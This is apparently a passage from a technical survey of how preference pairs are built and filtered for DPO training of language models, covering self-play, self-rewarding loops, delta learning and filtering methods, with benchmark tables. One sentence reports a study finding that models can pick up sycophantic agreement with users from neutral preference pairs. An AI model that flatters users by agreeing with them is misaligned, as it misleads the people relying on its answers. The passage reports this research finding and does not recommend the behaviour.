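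In 2024, Yin and colleagues compared SAPO with plain DPO and SPIN on a dataset of 7,600 dialogues. DPO used both the chosen and rejected responses in the dataset, while SPIN and SAPO used only the chosen ones. In the table, the benchmark average covers six tests of knowledge and reasoning, IFEval measures how well a model follows checkable instructions, and MT-Bench is a conversation test that GPT-4 scores out of 10.

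| Starting model | Method | Benchmark average | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 63.3 | 45.5 | 7.04 |
| Llama-3-8B | SPIN | 64.4 | 45.9 | 7.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | SAPO | 65.2 | 48.3 | 7.38 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 63.6 | 35.3 | 7.18 |
| Mistral-7B | SPIN | 64.6 | 38.7 | 7.00 |
| Mistral-7B | SAPO | 64.7 | 44.6 | 7.38 |

SAPO came first throughout, but its lead over SPIN on the benchmark average was only 0.8 and 0.1 points. With a fixed reference model, SAPO on Llama averaged 64.5 and scored 44.3 on IFEval, roughly level with SPIN, so the moving reference model may account for most of the lead. On Mistral, part of the gain may come from shorter answers. On another chat benchmark, SAPO cut the average answer from more than 8,000 characters in the starting model to about 2,800.

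Yin and colleagues also tested Llama with the loss from ORPO, a DPO variant without a reference model. When they replaced the averaged copy and the buffer with fresh samples from the current policy, IFEval fell from 50.4 to 36.7, although MT-Bench barely changed. They attribute the fall to the policy's volatility during training. Generating whole rejected responses instead of segments raised IFEval slightly, from 50.4 to 52.0, and lowered MT-Bench from 7.45 to 7.32. These results give stronger support for the averaging and the buffer than for the segments.

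### Choosing a pair from several samples

SPIN and SAPO both need a good response for every prompt. When only prompts are available, the usual approach is to sample $n$ responses from the policy (typically five), score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. More samples should in principle help, since the best of 200 responses is usually better than the best of five.

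*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that sampling more responses per prompt does not help when the pair is always the best response against the worst. The study increased the number of responses, $n$, from 5 to 200 for four models based on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. Performance fluctuated or declined for three of the models, and improved slightly before declining for the fourth.

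The rejected response is probably the reason. If rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best and worst of five samples lie on average 1.2σ above and below the mean. With 200 samples the distance is 2.7σ, so the gap between best and worst grows from 2.3σ to 5.5σ. The worst of 200 responses is a rare failure that the model can easily learn to distinguish from a good answer, and learning to avoid it does little to correct the model's ordinary mistakes. Xiao and colleagues recorded the training loss for six kinds of pair. Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest loss but not the best model, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting.

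To find a better rule, they drew 200 samples per prompt and picked seven responses: those with the highest and lowest rewards, and those closest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ. Seven responses give 21 possible pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each of the four models. The best results came from rejecting the response at μ − 2σ and choosing the one at μ + 2σ or the maximum. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, choosing μ + 2σ over μ − 2σ gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than choosing the highest-reward response over the lowest. Choosing μ + 2σ over μ + σ gave only 34.6%, because the responses were too similar in quality to teach the model much.

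In the simpler final recipe of Xiao and colleagues, the chosen response is the best of all $n$ samples and the rejected response is the worst of five random ones. They describe the worst of five as a proxy for μ − 2σ, although under a normal distribution it averages closer to μ − 1.2σ. With this rule, performance rose steadily as $n$ increased from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200.

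The size of the benefit depends on the baseline. With 400 samples per prompt, the recipe gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-corrected win rate of 49.1%, against 42.0% for pairing the best sample with the worst. But a published DPO result with only five samples per prompt was 48.2%, so the recipe gained less than one point while using 80 times as many samples, all of which also had to be scored. Even that small difference is uncertain, because the two results come from different research groups' training set-ups. The evidence more firmly supports not using the very worst sample as the rejected response when many samples are drawn.

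### One offline pass or repeated rounds

Samples from the starting model are on-policy only at the beginning of training. Iterative DPO keeps them current by training in rounds, each of which generates new samples, scores them and runs DPO again. Online DPO generates and labels pairs continuously during training. Both usually do better than offline DPO, which makes a single pass over a fixed dataset.

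Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested this advantage by giving offline and iterative DPO the same initial data. They trained one reward model as the ground truth, using it to label a dialogue dataset and later to evaluate the results. Offline DPO trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model directly on the labelled pairs. For iterative DPO, they trained a second reward model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to pick the best and worst of the policy's samples over three rounds.

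Offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3% against the starting model's answers and the dataset's chosen responses. Iterative DPO reached 41.2% after one round and 61.8% after two, and overtook offline DPO only after the third, at 72.7%. The three rounds took 2.67 hours in total, compared with 0.92 hours for offline DPO.

The gain is commonly thought to arise because on-policy samples let the model correct its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues identify another cause, which is that a separate reward model learns the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, even though both are trained on the same pairs. The separate model matched the true preference probabilities more closely and more often picked the truly best and worst of 2 to 16 samples. The implicit reward is a sum of log-ratios over all the tokens of a response, and is flexible enough to memorise randomly flipped labels, which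 a reward model of the same size with only one output number could not do.

To use the reward model's preference predictions without new samples, they trained a model with DPO on soft labels, which combine the dataset's label with the reward model's predicted preference probability. In 1.55 hours, the win rate rose to 68.0%, about halfway between the win rates of offline and iterative DPO. The better preference model therefore seems to explain a good part of iterative DPO's advantage, and the on-policy samples could explain the rest.

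The benefit of repeated rounds depends on the quality of the labels. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in the initial data, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%. Flipping 45% made the labels almost random, and offline DPO fell to 37.6%. Iterative DPO fell more, to 19.3% in the first round and 11.3% by the third, because each round trained the policy further on the reward model's mistakes.

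### Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

Reward models and human labels both judge individual responses. It takes less work to assume that a larger model usually answers better than a smaller one and pair their outputs without checking. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that such pairs can improve a model even if neither response is as good as what the model already writes. DPO can learn from the difference in quality between the two responses, the "delta", and improve the model in the same direction.

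A toy experiment shows this effect, and also shows that a preference pair sets the direction of change but not how far the model moves. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO with three headings preferred to two raised it to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

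To improve general quality, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented model that had been through SFT but not DPO. The standard DPO data for this model uses answers from several strong models and about $10,000 worth of labels from GPT-4o. They instead paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. Training on these pairs raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the standard data. The larger Qwen model itself averaged 57.5, about the same as Tülu-3-8B-SFT before this training. GPT-4o also preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs, which suggests that model size was a reasonable label.

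They prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a classifier is a vector and its accuracy depends on its angle to an ideal vector. Training the student to prefer one teacher's labels over another's moves its vector roughly along the difference between the two teachers' vectors. If the teachers' cosine similarities to the ideal are 0.3 and 0.1, the difference has a component of 0.2 in the ideal direction, which can help even a student whose own similarity is 0.6. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. In high dimensions, these errors are usually almost perpendicular to the student's, so they rarely reinforce its mistakes. But they accumulate, so training for too long can cancel the benefit.

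Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets from all pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance improved until the average gap between the ratings of chosen and rejected responses reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse than it was before training. The likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses fell in these runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

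Ettinger and colleagues applied the idea to Olmo 3. They took responses that no longer provided a useful training signal by themselves and paired them with much worse ones, which restored the signal. They describe this DPO stage as a way to gain capabilities beyond what SFT can provide.

Results from a single pair of models may not carry over to other students. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested five such pairs on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and found an average gain of 0.55 points across seven benchmarks, compared with 3.2 points from OLMo 2's mixed preference dataset. Geng and colleagues had found that data from a single pair worked as well as OLMo 2's preference data, but their student had 7 billion parameters and had only been through SFT. A mixed dataset draws on many models, so it may contain a wider range of useful differences.

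Pairs can also transmit unintended differences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up a tendency to agree with the user from pairs on neutral topics. Its tests include delta-learning data. Checking the prompts for sensitive content would not reveal such a transfer.

The stronger and weaker answers can come from the same model. In *G-Zero* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues train a second model, the proposer, to write questions with hints. The main model answers each question with and without the hint, and DPO treats the answer with the hint as the chosen one. The proposer's reward is how much the hint lowers the log-probability of the unassisted answer, averaged over its tokens. This reward favours difficult questions and informative hints. DPO trains only on the half of the pairs where this drop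 is smaller, to avoid pulling the model too far from its usual output. Huang and colleagues report gains of up to 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. However, no judge checks whether the hint improved the answer, and a misleading hint can also shift the model's output. Their theoretical guarantee therefore holds only if few pairs have the worse answer marked as chosen.

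### Letting the model judge itself

A reward model that never changes may become a poor judge as the policy improves. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the policy itself as the judge. In each round, the model writes several answers to a prompt and then grades them. The grades determine the preference pairs used to train the model with DPO, and the newly trained model writes and grades the answers in the next round. The method is meant to improve the model's judgement along with its answers.

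The grading instructions can be simple. The version printed in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) awards up to five points. An answer earns the first point for being relevant, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way.

After three rounds with Llama 2 70B, Yuan and colleagues' model outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a strong result at the start of 2024. Its ability to judge also improved. Yin and colleagues caution that the method suits larger models because it depends heavily on the model's judgement. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that the method also performs poorly in mathematics, and proposes having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning instead of whole answers.

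A model can only learn from its own judgement if that judgement contains something its answers do not yet reflect. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a stripped-down case in which the reward for an answer is simply its log-probability under the current policy. With that policy as the reference model, the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

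With β = 1, if an answer has a 60% probability and there is only one alternative, its probability rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two. The loop narrows the range of outputs by making likely answers more likely. This helps if the likely answers are usually the better ones, but otherwise reinforces mistakes.

*CREAM* (2024) tries to reduce the damage from unreliable judgements by comparing how the models from successive rounds rank the same answers. If the rankings agree, training relies mostly on the pairs as labelled. If they disagree, it gives more weight to the same pairs with their labels reversed, which partly cancels the effect of the original labels. On five benchmarks, a Llama-3 model averaged 80.2 before self-rewarding training. With the implicit reward as the score, two rounds of plain self-rewarding raised the average to 80.7, and two rounds of CREAM raised it to 83.4.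 With a judging prompt instead, plain self-rewarding lowered the average to 77.2. Agreement between rounds doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, because two successive models can share the same mistake.

### When self-judging breaks down

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, studied how accurate a model's judgement has to be for the loop to work. They define self-reward fidelity as the agreement between the model and an outside judge, here GPT-5, on answers sampled from the current model. For yes-or-no verdicts, such as safe or unsafe, it is the percentage of answers on which the two agree. Fidelity can change during training because the model's answers change.

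The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions for three rounds. At the start, its fidelity was 84.8%, and GPT-5 judged 89.9% of its answers acceptable. Ordinary self-rewarding training raised answer quality to 92.2% and fidelity to 91.1%. To test the effect of a less reliable judge, Zhu and colleagues flipped some of the model's correct verdicts in the first round only. In a control, the original model remained the judge throughout while the policy kept learning from new answers. The two versions shared the same first round, so any later difference comes from the changing judge. The table shows changes in answer quality in percentage points.

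| Initial fidelity | Total change, self-judging | First round | Later rounds, self-judging | Later rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +0.3 | +1.9 | −1.6 | 0 to −0.1 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 | +1.1 | −7.2 | 0 to −0.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1%, the faulty labels did almost no immediate harm. Nearly all of the decline came in the next two rounds, when the model produced the labels without further interference. The model uses the same parameters to write and judge answers, so an update on bad labels can also distort its judgements in the next round. Zhu and colleagues prove that a single update can have this effect if it points in the wrong direction for the judge, but they do not prove that this leads to the whole collapse.

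The loop can fail without artificial errors. Llama-3.2-3B began with an answer quality of 88.6%, almost the same as the larger model's, but its fidelity was only 71.8%. Three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training reduced its answer quality to 45.4%. With CREAM, it still fell to 56.4%. Zhu and colleagues designed a defence that weakens the part of each update most likely to change the model's verdicts, which kept quality at 84.4%. They also found that changing only the training prompts can make self-rewarding training collapse.

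Freezing the judge is a simpler precaution. For Llama-3.1-8B without artificial errors, a frozen judge led to a final answer quality of 91.5%, only 0.7 points below full self-judging. In this case, letting the judge change during training brought little benefit and caused most of the damage when it failed. A frozen judge can still be wrong, and it might fall behind a model that keeps improving over many more rounds.

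The fidelity at which training starts to fail depends on the model and the task. When Zhu and colleagues corrected some of Llama-3.2-3B's verdicts, its answer quality still stopped improving at an initial fidelity of 75% to 77%. Their results are point estimates without significance tests, so 80% is not a general safety threshold. Measuring fidelity before training and after each round, on fresh answers from the current model, is more useful. In one test, the standard deviation of these estimates was 3 to 4 points with 32 outside labels and 1 to 2 points with 256. The smaller sample can reveal a collapse, but it cannot reliably distinguish the 84.8% at which Llama-3.1-8B improved from the 80.6% at which it stalled.

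## Filtering preference pairs

Every method of making preference pairs produces some bad ones. The chosen response may be poor, the label may be wrong, or the two responses may be so close in quality that the label is little better than random. Filtering removes such pairs before or during training. It requires scoring the responses, usually with a reward model or a language model judge, and the trained model loses whatever it could have learned from the discarded pairs. Researchers disagree mainly about which pairs to remove.

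### Removing chosen responses that the policy can beat

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, compared each chosen response with what the policy itself can write. Their method, filtered DPO (fDPO), first trains a reward model on the preference dataset. It then repeats four steps in every epoch:

1. The policy writes one new answer to each prompt in the dataset.
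2. The reward model scores the new answer and the chosen response.
3. If the new answer scores higher, the pair leaves the dataset permanently.
4. DPO trains for one epoch on the remaining pairs.

fDPO compares the new answers only with the chosen responses, not the rejected ones. Unlike online DPO, it never trains the policy on the new answers, so it depends less on an accurate reward model.

Because the policy writes only one answer per prompt, a good chosen response can fail by bad luck and a poor one can pass. Repeating the check reduces this noise. In one of Morimura and colleagues' experiments, half of the chosen responses were the better of two samples from the SFT model, and the other half were the best of 16. If the reward model were exact and the policy never changed, a new answer would beat the better of two with probability 1/3 and the best of 16 with probability 1/17. After eight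 checks, 20% of the best-of-two responses and 67% of the best-of-16 responses would remain. In real training, fewer of both survive because the policy improves.

Repeating the filter does not correct the reward model's mistakes, because a poor chosen response that the model scores too highly tends to pass every time. Morimura and colleagues found that the filter caught a smaller share of the remaining poor pairs in later epochs, as these overrated responses made up more of them. They also tried keeping a pair when the new answer scored only slightly higher than the chosen response, but discarding every pair in which the new answer scored higher worked best.

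### Why a bad chosen response does more harm

Training on a preference pair with DPO can harm a model by making a bad chosen response more likely or a good rejected response less likely. Morimura and colleagues argue that bad chosen responses do more harm. Most prompts have many good answers, so a model that gives one of them less often can still give the others. But probabilities add up to one, so making a bad answer more likely reduces the total probability of all other answers, including the good ones.

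They add a mathematical argument. A small training step changes the probability of a response by approximately

$$\Delta\pi(y\mid x) \approx \pi(y\mid x)\,\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 3% and the rejected one 1%, and a training step raises the first log-probability by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. The chosen response gains about 0.3 percentage points, while the rejected one loses about 0.1. The probability of the more likely response changes more, and Morimura and colleagues expect the chosen response to be the more likely one as training proceeds.

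The argument assumes that the gradients of the two log-probabilities have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular, so that changing the probability of one response hardly affects that of the other. Morimura and colleagues found this to be roughly true for 16 continuations of "Let's talk about" by GPT-2 large. That open-ended prompt is a favourable case, since two answers to the same question usually have much more in common. Razin and colleagues found that such similarity can cause likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely, whether it is good or bad.

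Geng and colleagues' results on delta learning are harder to reconcile with fDPO, because their chosen responses came from a model only about as good as the policy being trained. fDPO would probably have discarded many of those pairs. A chosen response worse than what the policy can generate may still be useful if the rejected response is worse in an informative way, but fDPO does not use the rejected response when filtering.

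### What the fDPO experiments found

The main test used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's HH data, which has one set of dialogues for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Each set had over 42,000 training examples. A quarter of the responses came from the original data, and the SFT model generated the rest. Morimura and colleagues labelled the pairs with a public reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard. The table gives means and standard errors over three seeds.

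| Data | Method | Gold reward (SFT model = 0) | GPT-4o win rate over SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | DPO | 1.42 ± 0.08 | 0.543 ± 0.015 |
| Helpfulness | fDPO | 1.94 ± 0.02 | 0.628 ± 0.001 |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 2.66 ± 0.12 | 0.891 ± 0.003 |
| Harmlessness | fDPO | 3.20 ± 0.06 | 0.944 ± 0.005 |

The gold model labelled the training pairs and graded the results, and fDPO's filter was a reward model trained on those labels, so a higher gold reward is weak evidence of better answers. GPT-4o's judgements are stronger evidence because it had no part in the labelling. Two human annotators also preferred fDPO's answers to DPO's, in 66% of comparisons for helpfulness and 60% for harmlessness, but they judged only 50 prompts of each type. When half of the responses came from the original data, fDPO's gain in win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, shrank from 8.5 to 2.7 points for helpfulness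 but grew from 5.3 to 9.9 for harmlessness.

DPO trained for four epochs, and fDPO for up to eight. The extra epochs did not require more computation, because the dataset shrank during training. A run took about 2.5 days with fDPO, including training the reward model, and 2.8 days with DPO. But the pairs that were never filtered out were used twice as many times as in DPO, so the longer schedule may explain some of the difference in results.

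Morimura and colleagues also argue that DPO is more sensitive to response quality than RLHF is. With a 160-million-parameter model, DPO did worse on a mixture of best-of-two and best-of-16 pairs than on best-of-16 pairs alone, while RLHF did about equally well on both. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, fDPO on the mixture matched DPO on the best-of-16 pairs. However, the best-of-16 pairs also had a wider gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. For the smaller model, the average gap in gold reward was 1.8 for these pairs and 1.0 for the best-of-two pairs. The experiment therefore cannot show whether DPO benefited from the higher quality of the chosen responses or from the wider gap.

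### Checking labels with a reward model

fDPO needs new answers in every epoch. A cheaper filter scores the dataset once and removes pairs in which a reward model prefers the rejected response. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, audited five public DPO datasets this way. In four of them, the reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a dataset of code, perhaps because errors in code are easier to spot.

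A disputed label may still be correct. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two responses differ in reward by 1, even a judge that knew the true rewards would agree with only 73% of the labels, and real reward models also make mistakes. Reliable labels don't guarantee good training either. DPO on the code dataset raised a Llama-3.1-8B model's average over 14 benchmarks only from 50.1 to 50.2, while DPO on TuluDPO, a broad general-purpose dataset with more disputed labels, raised it to 54.0.

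Djuhera and colleagues then built a new mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets. The first version kept pairs with well-written prompts if the reward model scored the chosen response above the rejected one and did not give the chosen response a low score. They added more pairs in two later steps. The table shows average scores over the 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
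|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | about 270,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, filtered by quality and reward | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more maths and code | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| With more information-seeking and reasoning prompts | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The first version barely improved on TuluDPO for Llama, and for both models it did worse on instruction following and code. The filter had reduced the share of information-seeking prompts by about 20 percentage points compared with TuluDPO, and the share of reasoning prompts by about 13. Adding 20,000 pairs under looser rules then improved the averages by more than the original filtering had. The last 3,000 of these pairs had prompts of only average quality, which the first filter had rejected.

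Filtering alone cannot explain all of UltraMix's lead, because UltraMix also draws on four datasets besides TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues also chose the additions after seeing which benchmark scores had fallen, which favours the final version on those benchmarks. Counting the pairs for each type of task before and after filtering shows whether a quality score has removed most of a useful category, a loss that may not show in the average.

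### Whether to discard difficult pairs

Even when a label is correct, the two responses may differ only slightly. Two methods from 2025 remove such pairs. Selective DPO, by Gao and colleagues, discards the pairs with the highest validation loss, meaning the DPO loss under a model that was not trained on them. Deng and colleagues prefer pairs with large margins, measured with both an external reward model and DPO's implicit reward. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue for keeping difficult pairs but training on them with a different loss.

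Pang and colleagues measured difficulty by the gap between the ratings that language models had given the two responses. They agree that DPO works poorly on pairs with small gaps. When they divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap and trained a model on 5,000 pairs from each, win rates fell as the gap narrowed. Their method, MixDPO, therefore runs DPO only on the pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, starting with the widest, and then runs SFT on the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the dataset. SFT does not use the rejected response, so it cannot lower the chosen response's probability along with the rejected one's.

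The table compares the methods on Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Arena-Hard is another benchmark in which a language model compares answers. Pang and colleagues ran Selective DPO themselves to get the figures shown for it.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
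| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

MixDPO did worse than both other methods on Arena-Hard, although Pang and colleagues describe its gains as consistent. Correcting for length cuts its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by more than half, so long answers probably explain much of the raw advantage. On Mistral-7B, MixDPO's length-corrected win rate was 7.7%, against 5.1% for DPO, and the two scored almost the same on Arena-Hard.

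The comparison of MixDPO with Selective DPO is less reliable than the one with plain DPO. When Pang and colleagues ran Selective DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its length-corrected win rate was 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO and more than 29% for MixDPO. A score so far below DPO's is more likely due to unsuitable settings than to a weakness of the method.

MixDPO's performance depends heavily on its threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the length-corrected win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%. At 1.5, where about half of the pairs went to SFT, the win rate fell to 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training. Pairs with moderate gaps thus seem to contain preference information that SFT cannot use, so a filter that keeps only the clearest pairs may be too strict.

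The three methods also mean different things by "difficult":

| Method | Sign of difficulty | Treatment of difficult pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Selective DPO | High DPO loss on a pair outside the training data | Removal |
| Deng and colleagues | Small margin in external and implicit rewards | Removal |
| MixDPO | Small gap between stored ratings | SFT on the chosen response |

Unlike the rating gap, validation loss depends on the model. A high loss can mean that the distinction is too subtle for the model or that the label is wrong. If two solutions to a maths problem differ in a single wrong step and a judge rates them 9 and 3, the pair is easy by its rating gap, but a small model may be unable to tell the two apart. Two equally good answers in different styles have no rating gap, but a model may predict the label easily if the dataset usually favours one of the styles. Razin and colleagues'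 CHES filter uses a third property, the similarity of the two responses' hidden embeddings.

Both sides avoid applying the DPO loss to the most difficult pairs, and they disagree only about whether the chosen responses in those pairs are still worth using. Pang and colleagues found that adding an SFT stage after DPO improved the length-corrected win rate. That result does not show that difficult pairs have special value, because SFT on chosen responses from easy pairs might have helped just as much.

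### Random choice as a baseline

The filters above apply to pairs that already have labels. Active selection instead chooses which pairs to label, to try to learn more from each label. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in online DPO in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. Their active method picked the prompts on which the policy was least certain, as measured by the lowest average log-probability of its sampled answers. From the answers to those prompts, it picked the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The baseline labelled the same number of pairs, chosen at random.

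Oh and colleagues tested four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on helpfulness, harmlessness and general instructions, using judges that ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate, although each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. They suggest that the policy's own answers are already informative enough that a random sample will do.

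Active selection did have one benefit: it limited the loss of general ability, mainly in Gemma-2B, the model most prone to collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. The standard deviation across seeds was 14 to 16 points because only some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average changed by less than half a point. The benefit was much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

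These runs also show that evaluating a selection method by win rate alone can be misleading. With the weakest judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while losing more than 10 points of benchmark accuracy. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, and their result does not apply directly to filters such as fDPO, which can use the labels. Still, a random subset of the same size is an easy baseline to add for any filter.

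### Requiring several evaluators to agree

A single score can hide a serious fault if a response does well in other respects. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept only responses on which several evaluators agreed. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote four responses to each of 13,559 prompts, giving 54,236 in total. Three copies of Qwen3-8B with different instructions scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and a fourth copy could deduct up to 0.15 for flaws in reasoning or unsupported claims.

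A response counted as desirable if all three scores were at least 7 and as undesirable if all three were at most 4. The variance of the scores also had to be below 2.5. A response with scores of 9, 9 and 5 failed, even though its average was 7.7. Only 1,871 responses (3.45%) passed, 951 of them desirable and 920 undesirable.

These are single responses, not preference pairs. The main experiment used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from responses individually labelled desirable or undesirable. DPO needs one of each for the same prompt, and only 614 prompts had both, which gave 742 pairs. The table shows results for Mistral, with standard deviations over four seeds.

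| Method | Training data | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 7.41 |
| KTO | 20,000 standard responses | 7.25 ± 0.07 |
| KTO | 1,871 random responses | 7.10 ± 0.11 |
| KTO | 1,871 filtered responses | 7.50 ± 0.05 |
| DPO | 10,000 standard pairs | 7.08 ± 0.06 |
| DPO | 742 filtered pairs | 7.35 ± 0.06 |

For KTO, the random subset shows that the gain did not come merely from training on less data. The DPO comparison has no such control. The 742 filtered pairs produced a better model than the 10,000 standard pairs did, but it was still slightly worse than the starting model. DPO may have done less damage with the filtered pairs simply because it took fewer steps. The standard pairs came from UltraFeedback, while the filtered ones contained Mistral's own answers, so the comparison changes the source of the data as well as its quality.

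Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct benefited less. The filter accepted almost the same share of its responses, 3.41%, but training with KTO on the 1,852 that passed lowered its MT-Bench score from 7.85 to 7.80, while DPO on the standard pairs lowered it to 7.55. Even for Mistral, the score on the mathematical questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suspect that the conciseness evaluator penalised long derivations and that few mathematical prompts passed the filter.

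The filtered data was slightly less varied than a random sample of the same size. Yao and colleagues sorted the full pool into 200 clusters by meaning, and the filtered data covered 184 of them while the random sample covered 187. Responses in the filtered data also shared a little more of their wording. These measurements describe the variety of the training data, not of the trained model's answers.

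Replacing the evaluators with Llama-3.1-70B or GPT-4o-mini changed more than a quarter of the selected responses but lowered the MT-Bench score by no more than 0.05 points. Removing the deduction for flaws added only 172 responses but lowered the score by 0.26. It is unclear why the smaller change in the data had a much larger effect, so the second result needs replication. Filtering took most of the 13.8 GPU-hours, and KTO training took only 0.6.

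### How the ranking rule changes the lesson

When responses must meet several requirements, how the ranking rule combines the scores determines what a model learns from the preference pairs. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) isolated this effect in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to write engine designs that were feasible and had the right mass. They scored one pool of designs for both properties and built several sets of 4,000 pairs from it, changing only the ranking rule. The starting model and training settings were the same for every set.

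The contrasts in the table measure how much better the chosen designs were than the rejected ones on each property. The last column gives the share of the trained model's designs that met both requirements, averaged over three seeds.

| Ranking rule | Feasibility contrast | Mass contrast | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility score plus mass score | 0.64 | 0.11 | 13.4% |
| Feasibility score times 0.005, plus mass score | 0.13 | 0.82 | 25.8% |
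| Feasibility score times 0.1, plus mass score | 0.48 | 0.52 | 31.2% |
| Feasibility as a pass-or-fail condition, then mass | 0.48 | 0.63 | 31.1% |

With the plain sum, the feasibility score dominated the ranking, so the model learned little about mass from the pairs. With a weight of 0.005, mass dominated and the model learned little about feasibility. That weight had been the best in validation for picking a single design from several candidates, but a rule that finds the best design does not necessarily produce the best pairs, because the rejected responses matter too. The two most successful rules shared only 15% of their pairs, so quite different pairs can lead to equally good models if they contrast well on both properties.

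Cieślak and Łubiński turned this observation into a method for choosing the weight and preregistered a test of it on a second task, designing programs that process heart signals. The method did not match the pass-or-fail rule in any of three model families. Measuring the contrast on each requirement is still a useful check on a set of pairs, but it does not reliably predict the result of training.

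### Thresholds for a first run

A model's technical report can provide a set of thresholds to start from. In building a family of Japanese and English models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, sampled four responses per prompt from each SFT model and had a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, score them. Most prompts received helpfulness scores from 1 to 10, and safety prompts received safety scores from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, subject to three conditions:

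| Condition | Helpfulness, scored 1–10 | Safety, scored 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen response | Above 6 | Above 3 |
| Score gap between the responses | At least 2 | At least 1 |
| Longer answer divided by shorter, in tokens | At most 1.5 | At most 1.5 |

The minimum score removes pairs with poor chosen responses, which was the aim of fDPO. Since the chosen response is the best of four samples from the model, a new sample would beat it only about one time in five at the start of training. The minimum gap removes near-ties, where the judge's preference is least reliable. The length limit makes it harder for the model to learn that longer answers are better. A chosen answer of 300 tokens, for example, can be paired only with a rejected answer of 200 to 450 tokens. The limit applies to the final answers, and the judge had instructions not to penalise differences in the length of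 the reasoning before them.

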